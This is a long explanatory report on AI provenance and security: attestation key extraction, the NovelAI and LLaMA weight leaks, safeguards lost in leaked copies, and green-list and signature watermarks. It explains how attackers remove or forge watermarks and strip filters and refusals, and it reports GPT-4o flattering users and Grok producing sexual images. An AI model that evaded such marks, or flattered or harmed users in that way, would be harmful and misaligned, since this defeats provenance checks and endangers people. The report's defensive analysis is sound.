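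Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan). An attacker can use the seed to compute the key for any firmware version, including ones AMD has yet to release, so requiring newer firmware no longer helps. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to load old firmware, which the server's remote management controller allows. A dishonest operator has that control, and a remote intruder might too.

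AMD said no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it disclosed in 2021. This answer is unconvincing, because the vulnerability is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and an attacker with the root seed can defeat AMD's defence. That defence was that customers would see the old firmware version in the report, but the attacker can put a false version there. Shen and Qin suggest write-protecting the circuits that store the seed, which would require new chips. Until then, customers worried about the operator have good reason to refuse reports from Milan processors.

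### Revoking a key that nobody has missed

Manufacturers can revoke an individual chip's certificate, and Flashbots notes that Intel does so for compromised hardware. Trust in attestation is in some ways easier to restore than trust in signed photographs. Each customer requests a fresh report, so old signatures don't need to stay valid and the revocation date matters little. Each chip also has its own key, so revoking one doesn't affect other people's servers.

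Misuse of an extracted key is hard to detect. Suppose a dishonest company buys one used Xeon server, extracts its PCK and runs a "confidential" chat service on ordinary machines that log every conversation. It signs a report for each customer with the right measurement and the right random number, and it can do this for a thousand virtual machines that do not exist. All the reports lead back to the same chip, but a customer normally sees only one of them, and several reports from one chip would not by themselves reveal the fraud because a real server also hosts many virtual machines. Each report goes privately to its customer, whereas Sigstore's signatures enter a public log, where TanStack's maintainers could look for entries they had not made.

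The theft also leaves no evidence. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation, and the server works as before afterwards. The company may have scrapped the server by then. If Intel learns of the theft and revokes the certificate, customers who check for revocation will reject the next report, but the company keeps every document it has already received. It can also switch to a key from a second server.

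An honest buyer of used hardware may not know whether someone has already copied its key. In the Intel community forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked how to restore trust in a machine whose key someone might have copied months or years before the machine was installed, and how long Intel takes to reject a compromised key. The post had no replies in November 2025.

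### Tying reports to known machines

Because a theft may go undetected, the remaining defence is to accept reports only from machines that an identified organisation keeps under guard. This works even against a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate binds the key to an identifier of the chip it came from. A thief can change everything else in the report, but the forgery fails if the identifier is not on the customer's list of guarded machines.

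In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) uses certificates to list the chips in an owner's servers. The owner reads each chip's identifier and signs it with its own certificate authority. A customer first checks the manufacturer's signature on the chip's attestation report, then looks for an owner's certificate with the same identifier. The owner can revoke a certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel chips.

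*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's tools for producing these statements are new, and the first release of its generator, announced in Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, supports reading out machine identifiers. Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) instead links the attestation report to a separate security chip, a trusted platform module (TPM), for which the data centre issues a certificate.

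| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD only | Other owners cannot readily use it |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner | Intel only | Do not check the operator's software |
| DCEA | The data centre, through a TPM | Prototype on Intel TDX at Google Cloud | Takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's report alone |
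| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Chips in a shared public register | Needs inspections and other costly proofs |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | Intel, AMD and Arm | Each customer must decide which owners to trust |

The Arm tests for TEE Anchor used an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

These schemes assume that nobody copied the chip's key before the owner registered it. If someone did, reports forged with that key will match the owner's list. Intel's endorsements use an identifier that the owner can renew with a factory reset, so a reset on arrival should leave the old key tied to an identifier that nobody endorsed. A reset before a sale also keeps the buyer from posing as the former owner. Sakurai's scheme uses the chip's own identifier and leaves resettable identifiers to future work, so reports forged with a key stolen before registration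 would presumably still pass.

A guarded site also does not stop Shen and Qin's attack, which someone can carry out through the management system of a server in an endorsed data centre. It is no help either when the customer distrusts the site's owner. If an AI company rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider's endorsement shows that the AI company cannot open the machines, and the customer has to trust only the provider's physical security. If the AI company owns the data centre, endorsing its own machines adds little to its promise not to look at the customer's data.

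## The NovelAI and LLaMA weight leaks

In October 2022 hackers published the image generator of NovelAI, a small subscription service, and in March 2023 somebody posted Meta's language model LLaMA on the forum 4chan. Neither leak involved breaking a signature. Both companies demanded that websites take down the material, and both models stayed in circulation. Intel can revoke the certificate of a chip whose attestation key has leaked, if somebody notices the leak, but nobody has a comparable remedy for leaked model weights.

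### NovelAI, October 2022

The US company Anlatan runs NovelAI, which sells online tools for writing stories and making pictures. Its image service opened on 3 October 2022 and cost $10 to $25 a month. Anlatan had built the image model by training Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, on a large collection of anime drawings. On 6 October, hackers attacked NovelAI's server and published the model and its training code. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) describes how anyone could then download the files and make the same kind of pictures at home for free.

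The leak reached people who could not have bought the service. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and language, payment and policy barriers kept foreign ones out, but the leaked files and tutorials for them spread quickly on Chinese social media. According to a log on novelai.dev, a Chinese-language guide, by 10 October the program most hobbyists used to run image models would start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later it had a setting that brought its pictures close to those of the official service. The log's 19 October entry includes a notice that download links were going dead and a request for readers with spare capacity to host backups.

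Anlatan was still trying to remove copies at the end of November. GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice in which the company complained about a repository containing links to the leaked software and a copy of its server code. Anlatan had caught the same user once before. The notice also listed 23 forks, which are copies of a repository under other users' accounts, because GitHub requires the complainant to name each one. Removing them took down the links and the code but not the model files, which were stored elsewhere.

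It is harder to establish what other people built from the leaked model. An anonymous post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, alleges that the anime model Anything V3 derives from it, and another commenter dismissed the posts as spam. Comparing hashes cannot settle such a dispute, because further training or blending with another model changes the hash completely. An investigator would have to compare the weights themselves.

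Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how an image generator affects the market for human artists. They collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site for commissioning art, and compared full-length drawings of anime characters with wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model could not draw well. Subtracting the change in wallpapers from the change in character drawings should remove seasonal effects common to both. They report that the average price of a drawing fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

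These percentages cannot all be right, since 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.80, which would mean that revenue fell by a fifth. The mistake is reading changes in logarithms as percentages. The price estimate is −0.643 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.643 is about 0.53, so the price fell by about 47%. By the same conversion, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%. The comparison also covers only two kinds of art, so it cannot separate the leak's effect from that of anything else that affected anime drawings in those months, including other generators. It still suggests that the leak mattered, even though the model's starting point was already public.

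### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta began accepting applications from researchers for access to LLaMA and approving them case by case. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and according to *Runaway LLaMA* it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested. About a week after applications opened, a 4chan user posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another.

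Futurism concluded that the LLaMA leak most likely came from someone with early access, who would not have needed to break in. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the model, and that someone had asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link.

Meta sent takedown requests. Vice quotes one that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made public. It described a user's copy of LLaMA as an unauthorised distribution that infringed Meta's copyright. Delangue warned users against uploading the weights, and the repository went offline. Such requests could not remove the torrented copies, because the files were on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them.

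*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites LLaMA as a reason to expect frequent leaks. Weight files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes, and people could share them without leaving a trace. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model needs 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Much of what people built on LLaMA worked equally well with authorised and leaked copies. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs the model on an ordinary laptop. The GGUF format, in which Liu and Tsai found many quantized copies of uncertain origin, comes from the same project. University researchers used LLaMA to make the chatbot Vicuna and, to comply with Meta's licence, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Users had to add these differences to a copy of Meta's weights, and a leaked copy gave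 the same result. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence.

### Why no signature was broken

The OpenSSF signing tool came out in 2025, after both leaks, but signing would not have prevented either one. If Meta had signed LLaMA, an exact torrent copy would still have verified as Meta's, because verification does not check whether the person holding the files has permission to have them.

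A signature can even help someone who receives stolen weights. Files posted by strangers on a forum may contain malware, and a valid signature from the developer would show that the person who posted them hadn't altered them. Similarly, the llama.cpp project published the hashes of the original LLaMA files so that users could check their downloads.

If somebody alters a leaked model, the signature no longer matches. This does not protect users in practice, because people who want a fine-tuned or compressed version expect it to differ from the original, and the programs that run models do not check for a signature. A developer could write a program that refuses unsigned weights, but users who control their own computers can run a different one. Encrypting the weights wherever they leave protected hardware makes theft harder but does not help once a readable copy has leaked.

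Revoking a certificate works only if software checks the certificate's status, and running a model involves no such check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public.

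### Safeguards outside the weights

Many of the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, were outside the model itself. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures that OpenAI reported. The company removed sexual material from the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and scanned finished pictures. It also required users to register with a verified email address, suspended suspicious accounts, and kept updating the system. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people.

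A thief who copied only the weights would have taken the effect of the filtered training data and left everything else behind. The same is true of other models.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | In a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, usage logs, suspensions | Provider's servers | Absent |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Separate programs around the model | Absent, or easy to switch off |
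| Signed Content Credentials | Provider's signing service | Absent, unless the signing key leaked too |
| Watermark added during generation | Software that runs the model | Absent, unless the user adds it |
| Watermark trained into the model | Weights | Present until somebody removes it |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Present until somebody retrains the model |
| Gaps left by filtered training data | Weights | Present until somebody teaches the model the missing material |
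| Later corrections | Provider's own copy | Never arrive |

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion openly in August 2022 with a filter for explicit pictures. The filter was a separate program that users could disable by changing one line of code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same point to labelling. A company that serves a model from its own computers can attach watermarks and credentials to everything the model makes, but someone who runs the weights at home can leave that software out.

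When a harmful picture made on a hosted service turns up, the provider may be able to use its logs to find the account that made it. The provider has no such record for pictures made with a leaked copy, and a missing credential doesn't distinguish them, because many ordinary pictures never had one.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in a model's weights, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Trained refusals are weak, and even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them. Filtering whole subjects out of the training data appears to last longer, at least for technical knowledge such as biology, because the user then has to supply what the model never learned.

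### How much a leak adds

The harm from a leak depends on what people could already download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. On those figures, a leading model leaked in January would give the public abilities it would otherwise get between July and the following January. Leaking a year-old model would add little.

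For some abilities, a head start of a few months matters a great deal. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 40 companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Had the weights leaked in the first week, defenders would have lost most of that head start. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to gain the most from freely available frontier weights. Many leaked image generators, by contrast, run on a home computer.

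A general measure of quality can also miss a gap that matters to particular users. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on data from which it had removed adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models with explicit tags on Civitai, a site where people share modified generators, and found 37,075 based on the 1.x versions but only 186 based on 2.x. Other changes to the model may have contributed to the difference, but users complained openly about the missing material. Kamachee and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering works. It is also evidence that a release is permanent, because people who disliked the filtered version could keep using the old one, and Stability AI could not take it back. If an unfiltered model leaked today, its users could likewise keep using it permanently.

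Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once an unprotected model is public, because many people who make abusive images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom small obstacles can stop. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is indirect, but it also gives companies a reason to send takedown notices after a leak, since the notices may stop casual users, though not determined ones.

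### Which models supply deepfake abuse

Recent evidence on sexual deepfakes points mainly to models that developers released on purpose. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten families of open-weight video generators that were popular in October 2025. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the explicit models they found on Civitai and in an archive of its content, and 41% of the other models. In searches of a group of Reddit forums, Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together made up about 86% of the results on explicit forums and 40% on the rest. Search results are a rough measure, and the researchers had to assume that explicit material in general indicates which models people use to make images of others without consent.

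*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual pictures of real people, and identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos. Fewer than half showed celebrities. Hive's commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan.

The detector picks the most likely model from those it knows, so these shares are estimates. It might well classify a descendant of NovelAI's leaked model as Stable Diffusion, which NovelAI's model was built on. Even so, Cui and colleagues describe all the leading models on the board as open-source, so people who make this material have had little need for stolen weights.

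Removing modified versions has worked poorly. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months. On the 4chan board, almost all the links to explicit models led to a single archive site. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

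Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent abuse if the provider's own controls are weak. Grok, xAI's chatbot, runs on the company's servers, yet in January 2026 it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of three million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. xAI could restrict the service afterwards, but Alibaba cannot restrict copies of its Wan model that people have already downloaded.

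### Detectors trained on a leaked model

Leaked weights also help people train detectors, which requires many examples known to come from the model. A hosted service charges for each example and refuses some requests, but anyone with the weights can generate as many as they need, including images the provider would block. The provider already has the weights, so a leak mainly helps outside researchers and platforms.

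It is unclear how much detectors improve after a leak. Cui and colleagues could trace most of their images to a likely model, so such tools can help identify which models an abusive community uses. But Hive's detector missed many photographs in which only the clothing was fake. The researchers trained a second detector on 206 images to catch these, and it found 2,363 more, about 15% of the 15,902 still images they identified. Users of a leaked model can also fine-tune it until its output no longer resembles the detector's training examples.

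### Stolen code and unauthorised access in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 drew headlines about stolen or leaked AI models, but the reports describe losses other than weights. After the TanStack attack in May, the group TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories that it said came from Mistral. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group wanted $25,000 for about 5 gigabytes of code used to train, test and run models, and threatened to publish it if nobody paid. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had accessed a code management system but said its core repositories, hosted services and research environments were unaffected. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) classifies the case as intellectual property theft.

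The size of the stolen data supports this account. At two bytes per weight, 5 gigabytes would hold 2.5 billion weights, about a third as many as the smallest LLaMA model has. Stolen code may help a competitor or expose passwords, which the owner can change. But nobody can run a model from its training code without the data and computing power to train it again.

In March, a packaging error at Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of Claude Code, its programming tool. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers this leak and the company's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Such firms can train their own models on Claude's answers, which produces new weights that a signature on Claude's files would not match. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the exposed code removed from GitHub, but The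 Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that a programmer had already used AI to rewrite it in other languages, and that version stayed up.

In April, a small Discord group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details exposed in an earlier breach at another company. The headline uses the word "leaked", but the report describes people using a model that stayed on someone else's servers. The group still had access when the report appeared, but Anthropic could end it by closing the route they had used, which Meta could not do in 2023.

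A security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez inferred that China must already have breached Mythos too, but offered no evidence beyond how easily the Discord group got in. The public record is a poor guide to whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. The people who took NovelAI's and Meta's files wanted to share them, but a government or competitor would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an unusually large data transfer may be the only sign the owner could notice.

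## Watermarks after the weights or the watermark key leak

People ran leaked copies of LLaMA and NovelAI's image generator without the developers' accounts, filters and logs. A watermark could in principle still identify a leaked copy's output, because the signal is in the text or picture itself. But the developer has to build the watermark into the weights, and further training tends to gradually remove it. If the watermark key leaks, the developer's own output is still marked, but a thief can put the same mark on anything, so the mark no longer shows where a text came from.

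### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the examples below treat each token as a word. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next word at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that tilts this draw:

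1. The software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to set a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fixed fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the score of every green word before the model draws.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green word by e², or about 7.4. If "quick" and "fast" are equally likely and only "quick" is green, the model picks "quick" about 88% of the time. After a different word, "fast" may be green instead, so readers see no consistent preference. Where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus changes almost nothing because that word's score is already so far ahead. Factual statements and code therefore carry less of the signal than free prose.

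The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many of the *T* words are green. Call this count *G*. Someone who doesn't know the key will pick a green word about a fraction γ of the time, so the expected count is γ*T*. The detector measures how far the real count lies above this, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

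Suppose a text has 200 words, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 110 of the words are green. An unmarked text would have 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The score is (110 − 50) / 6.1, or about 9.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which a 200-word text passes with 75 green words. In theory, only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

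*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the real rate is somewhat higher, because the formula is an approximation. For 200 words and a quarter green, an exact calculation gives about 6 in 100,000. Repetition can also cause false positives. The same pair of words always gets the same colour, so a person who repeats a phrase may collect many green words by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

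In tests on 200-token texts with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts. Most of those it missed left the model little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text. Researchers still use the same detection score, for example in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026).

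Newer Claude models use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The key and the last few words determine which of several suitable words the model picks, without favouring any of them overall. As with the green list, anyone with the key can detect the pattern. Anthropic describes a match as evidence that Claude probably had some part in a text, not that Claude wrote it.

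### What a stolen watermark key allows

A thief with the key can run the detector on any text. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that someone could scan a person's public posts to learn which subjects they need AI help with, then use this for phishing.

The key also makes the mark easier to remove. An editor has to reduce the green words in the 200-word example from 110 to 74 to bring it below the threshold. Without the key, the editor can't tell which words are green, and a quarter of the replacements will be green too. Each change also gives the next word a new list. On average, one change removes about 0.6 green words, so the editor has to replace about 60 of the 200. A thief who can see the lists can choose changes that turn two green words red at once, and might need only 18. The thief can also check that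 the text falls below the threshold before publishing it.

Stronger watermarks take more edits to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how many for a 1,000-word text that contains only green words, with half the vocabulary green. If an attacker who knows all the lists replaces 200 words in the most damaging way, the detection score is still about 6.3. In general, the attacker has to change roughly a quarter of a long text of this kind to remove the watermark.

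Forgery is the more serious danger for the provider. About 50 of the words in a 200-word human text will be green by chance, so someone with the key needs to swap in only 25 more to pass. A thief can also add the green bonus to another model and generate marked text in any quantity, because the detector's result doesn't depend on which model chose the words. Someone could use a model without safeguards to write bomb-making instructions or racist propaganda, and the detector would attribute them to a provider whose own service refuses such requests. Canon's old camera keys had the same weakness, since one secret both produced and checked the authentication data.

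The key for checking texts can leak from any platform, school or publisher that receives it. Huang and colleagues propose giving out restricted detection keys. In their example, a scientific conference gives each area chair a key that works only on texts about that chair's subject. Someone who obtains a leaked key can still test texts on that subject and edit them until the mark disappears, but learns nothing about the marks in texts on other subjects. The scheme needs a classifier that assigns the same subject to a text after small edits. A leak of the provider's master key would expose the marks in texts on every subject.

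A provider can instead keep the key and run the detector as an online service, so that no outsider holds a copy. Anthropic plans to do this. But Huang and colleagues note that anyone allowed to use a detector can keep changing a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI began working with Google in May 2026 to put SynthID marks in its images. If the two companies used the same key, a leak at either would make both companies' marks unreliable, whereas separate keys would limit the damage to one company.

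### Watermarks in leaked weights

The software that runs the model adds the green-list bonus, so text from a leaked copy run on other software has no watermark. Developers who publish their weights on purpose face the same problem, and most research on building watermarks into the weights is meant for them.

Stable Signature was an early attempt to build a watermark into an image generator's weights. In 2023 Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues retrained the decoder, the part of a generator that turns its internal representation into pixels, so that every picture contained the same hidden string of bits. A user could not switch this off by deleting a line of code. In 2024 Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed that further training of the generator removed the watermark without degrading the pictures.

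Watermarks for text models have the same problem. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested the methods of the time against changes users commonly make to open models. Quantization did little harm to the marks, so the compressed copies that most people run at home would usually keep them. But the marks did not reliably survive further training or merging, in which users average the weights of several models to combine their abilities.

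In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) measured how much further training weakens a watermark. They used a common method, in which a model learns to imitate the output of a copy that uses a green list. At a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised about 98% of the model's texts. After they trained copies further on German or mathematics, without trying to remove the watermark, the detector recognised only 15–25% of texts on the new subject and 28–40% of other texts.

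Merging is common, with more than 40,000 merged models public on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues therefore simulated it during training. At each step, they temporarily blended the watermarked model with the unmarked original and trained the blend to show the watermark. For one popular way of merging, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, without reducing text quality more than the ordinary method does.

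*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into word scores. It adds numbers to this layer that favour the words on one of several green lists, depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to favour the same list. After a separate model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still recognised 91% of those from one watermarked model and 79% of those from another.

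They also trained a marked Llama 2 model further on instructions and answers, which is how developers turn a raw model into an assistant, and compared four methods. The detector again flagged 1% of unmarked texts.

| Method | How the mark gets into the weights | Recognised afterwards, news-style text | Recognised afterwards, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | Model imitates a marked model | 95% | 9% |
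| GaussMark | Random noise added to some weights | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | Fixed preference for certain words | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | Preference that varies with meaning | 100% | 70% |

The losses on news-style text are much smaller than those Scharff and colleagues found outside the retrained subject, but the two teams used different models and amounts of training, so the figures are hard to compare. Both found the largest losses in the kind of text the new training covered, which is probably also the kind that the person doing the training wants to produce. The Unremovable method did as well as OpenStamp on answers, but it always favours the same words, which makes the pattern easier to work out and avoid.

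Bakshi and colleagues also continued training on ordinary web text to erase the marks. All four faded, OpenStamp's most slowly. Replacing the last layer and training a new one was much less effective. The model still wrote very poor text after 800 million tokens of training.

OpenStamp works only while the model's original last layer stays secret. Anyone who has both the original and the watermarked layer can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The developer can't destroy the original, because the detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models. Hackers who publish a company's internal files, as happened to NovelAI, may well have taken the unmarked model, whose output would have no watermark to detect. OpenStamp also gives no fixed false-positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary with the text's source.

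A mark that survives in leaked weights can also harm the developer. Users of a leaked copy can produce material that the developer's service would have blocked, and the detector will correctly attribute it to the developer's model but can't show whether it came from the service or the leaked copy. The developer could separate the two by using one key for the hosted service and another for the stored weights, provided both marks are strong enough to detect.

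Investigators can also identify a generator without using a watermark. For *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) secretly chose pixel positions for each image generator and trained a model to predict the pixels there. The prediction is most accurate on pictures from the generator it was trained on. The method picked the right source from 12 generators 99.17% of the time, and an investigator could try it on pictures from a leaked model because it requires no change to the weights. But it also distinguished closely related versions of one model, so pictures from a leaked copy that somebody had trained further would probably not match the original. Yao and Juarez also concede that if the secret for a generator leaks, verification for that generator is compromised.

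### Forging a watermark without the key

Attackers can also learn a watermark's pattern by studying marked output. They need to find only enough words that are often green in a given context, not the complete lists.

For images, Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* describes a developer known as Aloshdenny who claimed to have decoded Google's SynthID by comparing 200 plain black or white pictures from Gemini. He identified some of the signal's frequencies and could confuse the detector, but admitted he had not managed to erase the watermark. Google denied that his tool could systematically remove it.

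*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) simulated attackers who collect watermarked text answers and then try to produce harmful text that the provider's detector accepts. With 10 collected answers, at most 9% of attempts succeeded. With 10,000, attackers succeeded 79% of the time using the provider's own model and 63% using a smaller substitute. Collecting thousands of answers is realistic, since a popular service can easily give that many to one user.

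One defence against forgery uses several keys. The provider marks each answer with one key chosen at random. The detector tests a text against every key and accepts it as genuine only if exactly one matches. Attackers who collect answers without knowing which key marked each one learn a mixture of patterns, so their forgeries tend to match several keys.

Aremu and colleagues also calculated a limit on the attacker's success. Suppose there are *r* keys and a forged text matches each of them independently with probability *p*. The chance that it matches exactly one is

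*r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*r*−1)

This is largest when *p* is 1/*r*. With four keys, that gives a limit of 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or about 42%, however many answers the attacker has collected. Adding keys lowers the limit only slowly, and it never falls below about 37%. In the experiments, the attackers usually succeeded less often than the limit allows. Aremu and colleagues tested them on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ.

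| Number of keys | Calculated limit | Successful forgeries, AdvBench | Successful forgeries, RealHarmfulQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 42% | 21% | 18% |
| 6 | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 39% | 12% | 6% |

A different attack, which trains a model to imitate the watermarked text, succeeded 82% of the time on AdvBench against one key and 6% of the time against four keys.

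The defence makes the detector slightly less sensitive. Testing more keys gives more chances of an accidental match, so each key needs a higher threshold. With four keys, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts, compared with none for a single key. A text pasted together from several genuine answers may also match more than one key, so Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector flag such a text for review rather than label it a forgery.

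The calculated limit no longer holds if attackers can sort the answers by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave one attacker examples labelled by key, its success rate reached 65% against four keys. Attackers who had to group the answers themselves reached 62% against a watermark whose green list never changes and 45% against one whose list depends on the context. Attackers can forge some image watermarks from a single marked picture, and extra keys don't prevent this.

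Extra keys also don't protect against key theft. A thief who has stolen one of the four keys can mark a text with that key alone, and the detector will find exactly one match and accept the text as genuine. Aremu and colleagues assume that the provider stores its keys securely, and a provider that adopts their method has more keys to protect.

An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can still take a genuine marked answer and change a few words, for example by adding "not" to a sentence about whether a medicine is safe. Nearly all the green words remain, so the detector still attributes the altered text to the provider.

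### Watermarks that contain a signature

An ordinary digital signature fails to verify if someone adds a "not" to the text, but also if someone corrects a typo, so it is of little use on text that people routinely edit. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes a signature that is hidden in the text and tolerates a limited number of changes.

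They divide the text into blocks of equal length, and the provider's software proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a block in the usual way.
2. The software hashes the block with a special function. Two such hashes reveal whether the original blocks were nearly the same, which ordinary hashes do not.
3. It signs the hash with the provider's signing key.
4. It hides the hash and the signature in the next block by steering the model's choice of words.

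To check a text, the verifier extracts the hidden data from each block, verifies the signature, and compares the signed hash with the preceding block. A block with a few changed words still passes, but an unrelated block does not.

The guarantee is that an attacker who has collected any number of marked texts, and may also have the checking key, has only a negligible chance of producing a text that passes the check but isn't close to any of those marked texts. A provider could therefore publish the checking key, which would be unsafe with a green list. Small edits don't remove the mark, even if the editor has the checking key.

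The method can also recover the original wording of each block it checks. In the medicine example, the altered sentence might still pass, but the verifier would see that the provider's model wrote it without the "not". This makes the result much more useful in a dispute than a yes or no.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Standard hash functions and digital signatures are secure.
- The model has enough freedom in its choice of words to hide the data.
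- For the version with a secret checking key, a well-known problem about solving equations that contain random errors is hard.
- For the version with a public checking key, the hash function behaves like an ideal random function.

The public version also tolerates a smaller share of changes.

The main practical limit is that "close" refers only to substitutions. Inserting or deleting characters shifts all the later blocks out of alignment, so adding the word "not" fits the guarantee exactly only if it replaces text of equal length. The guarantee also excludes the last block, because no later block contains its signature. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of closeness misses many ways of removing a watermark, and suggest that signatures tolerating insertions and deletions are achievable. They give proofs but do not test the scheme on a working chatbot.

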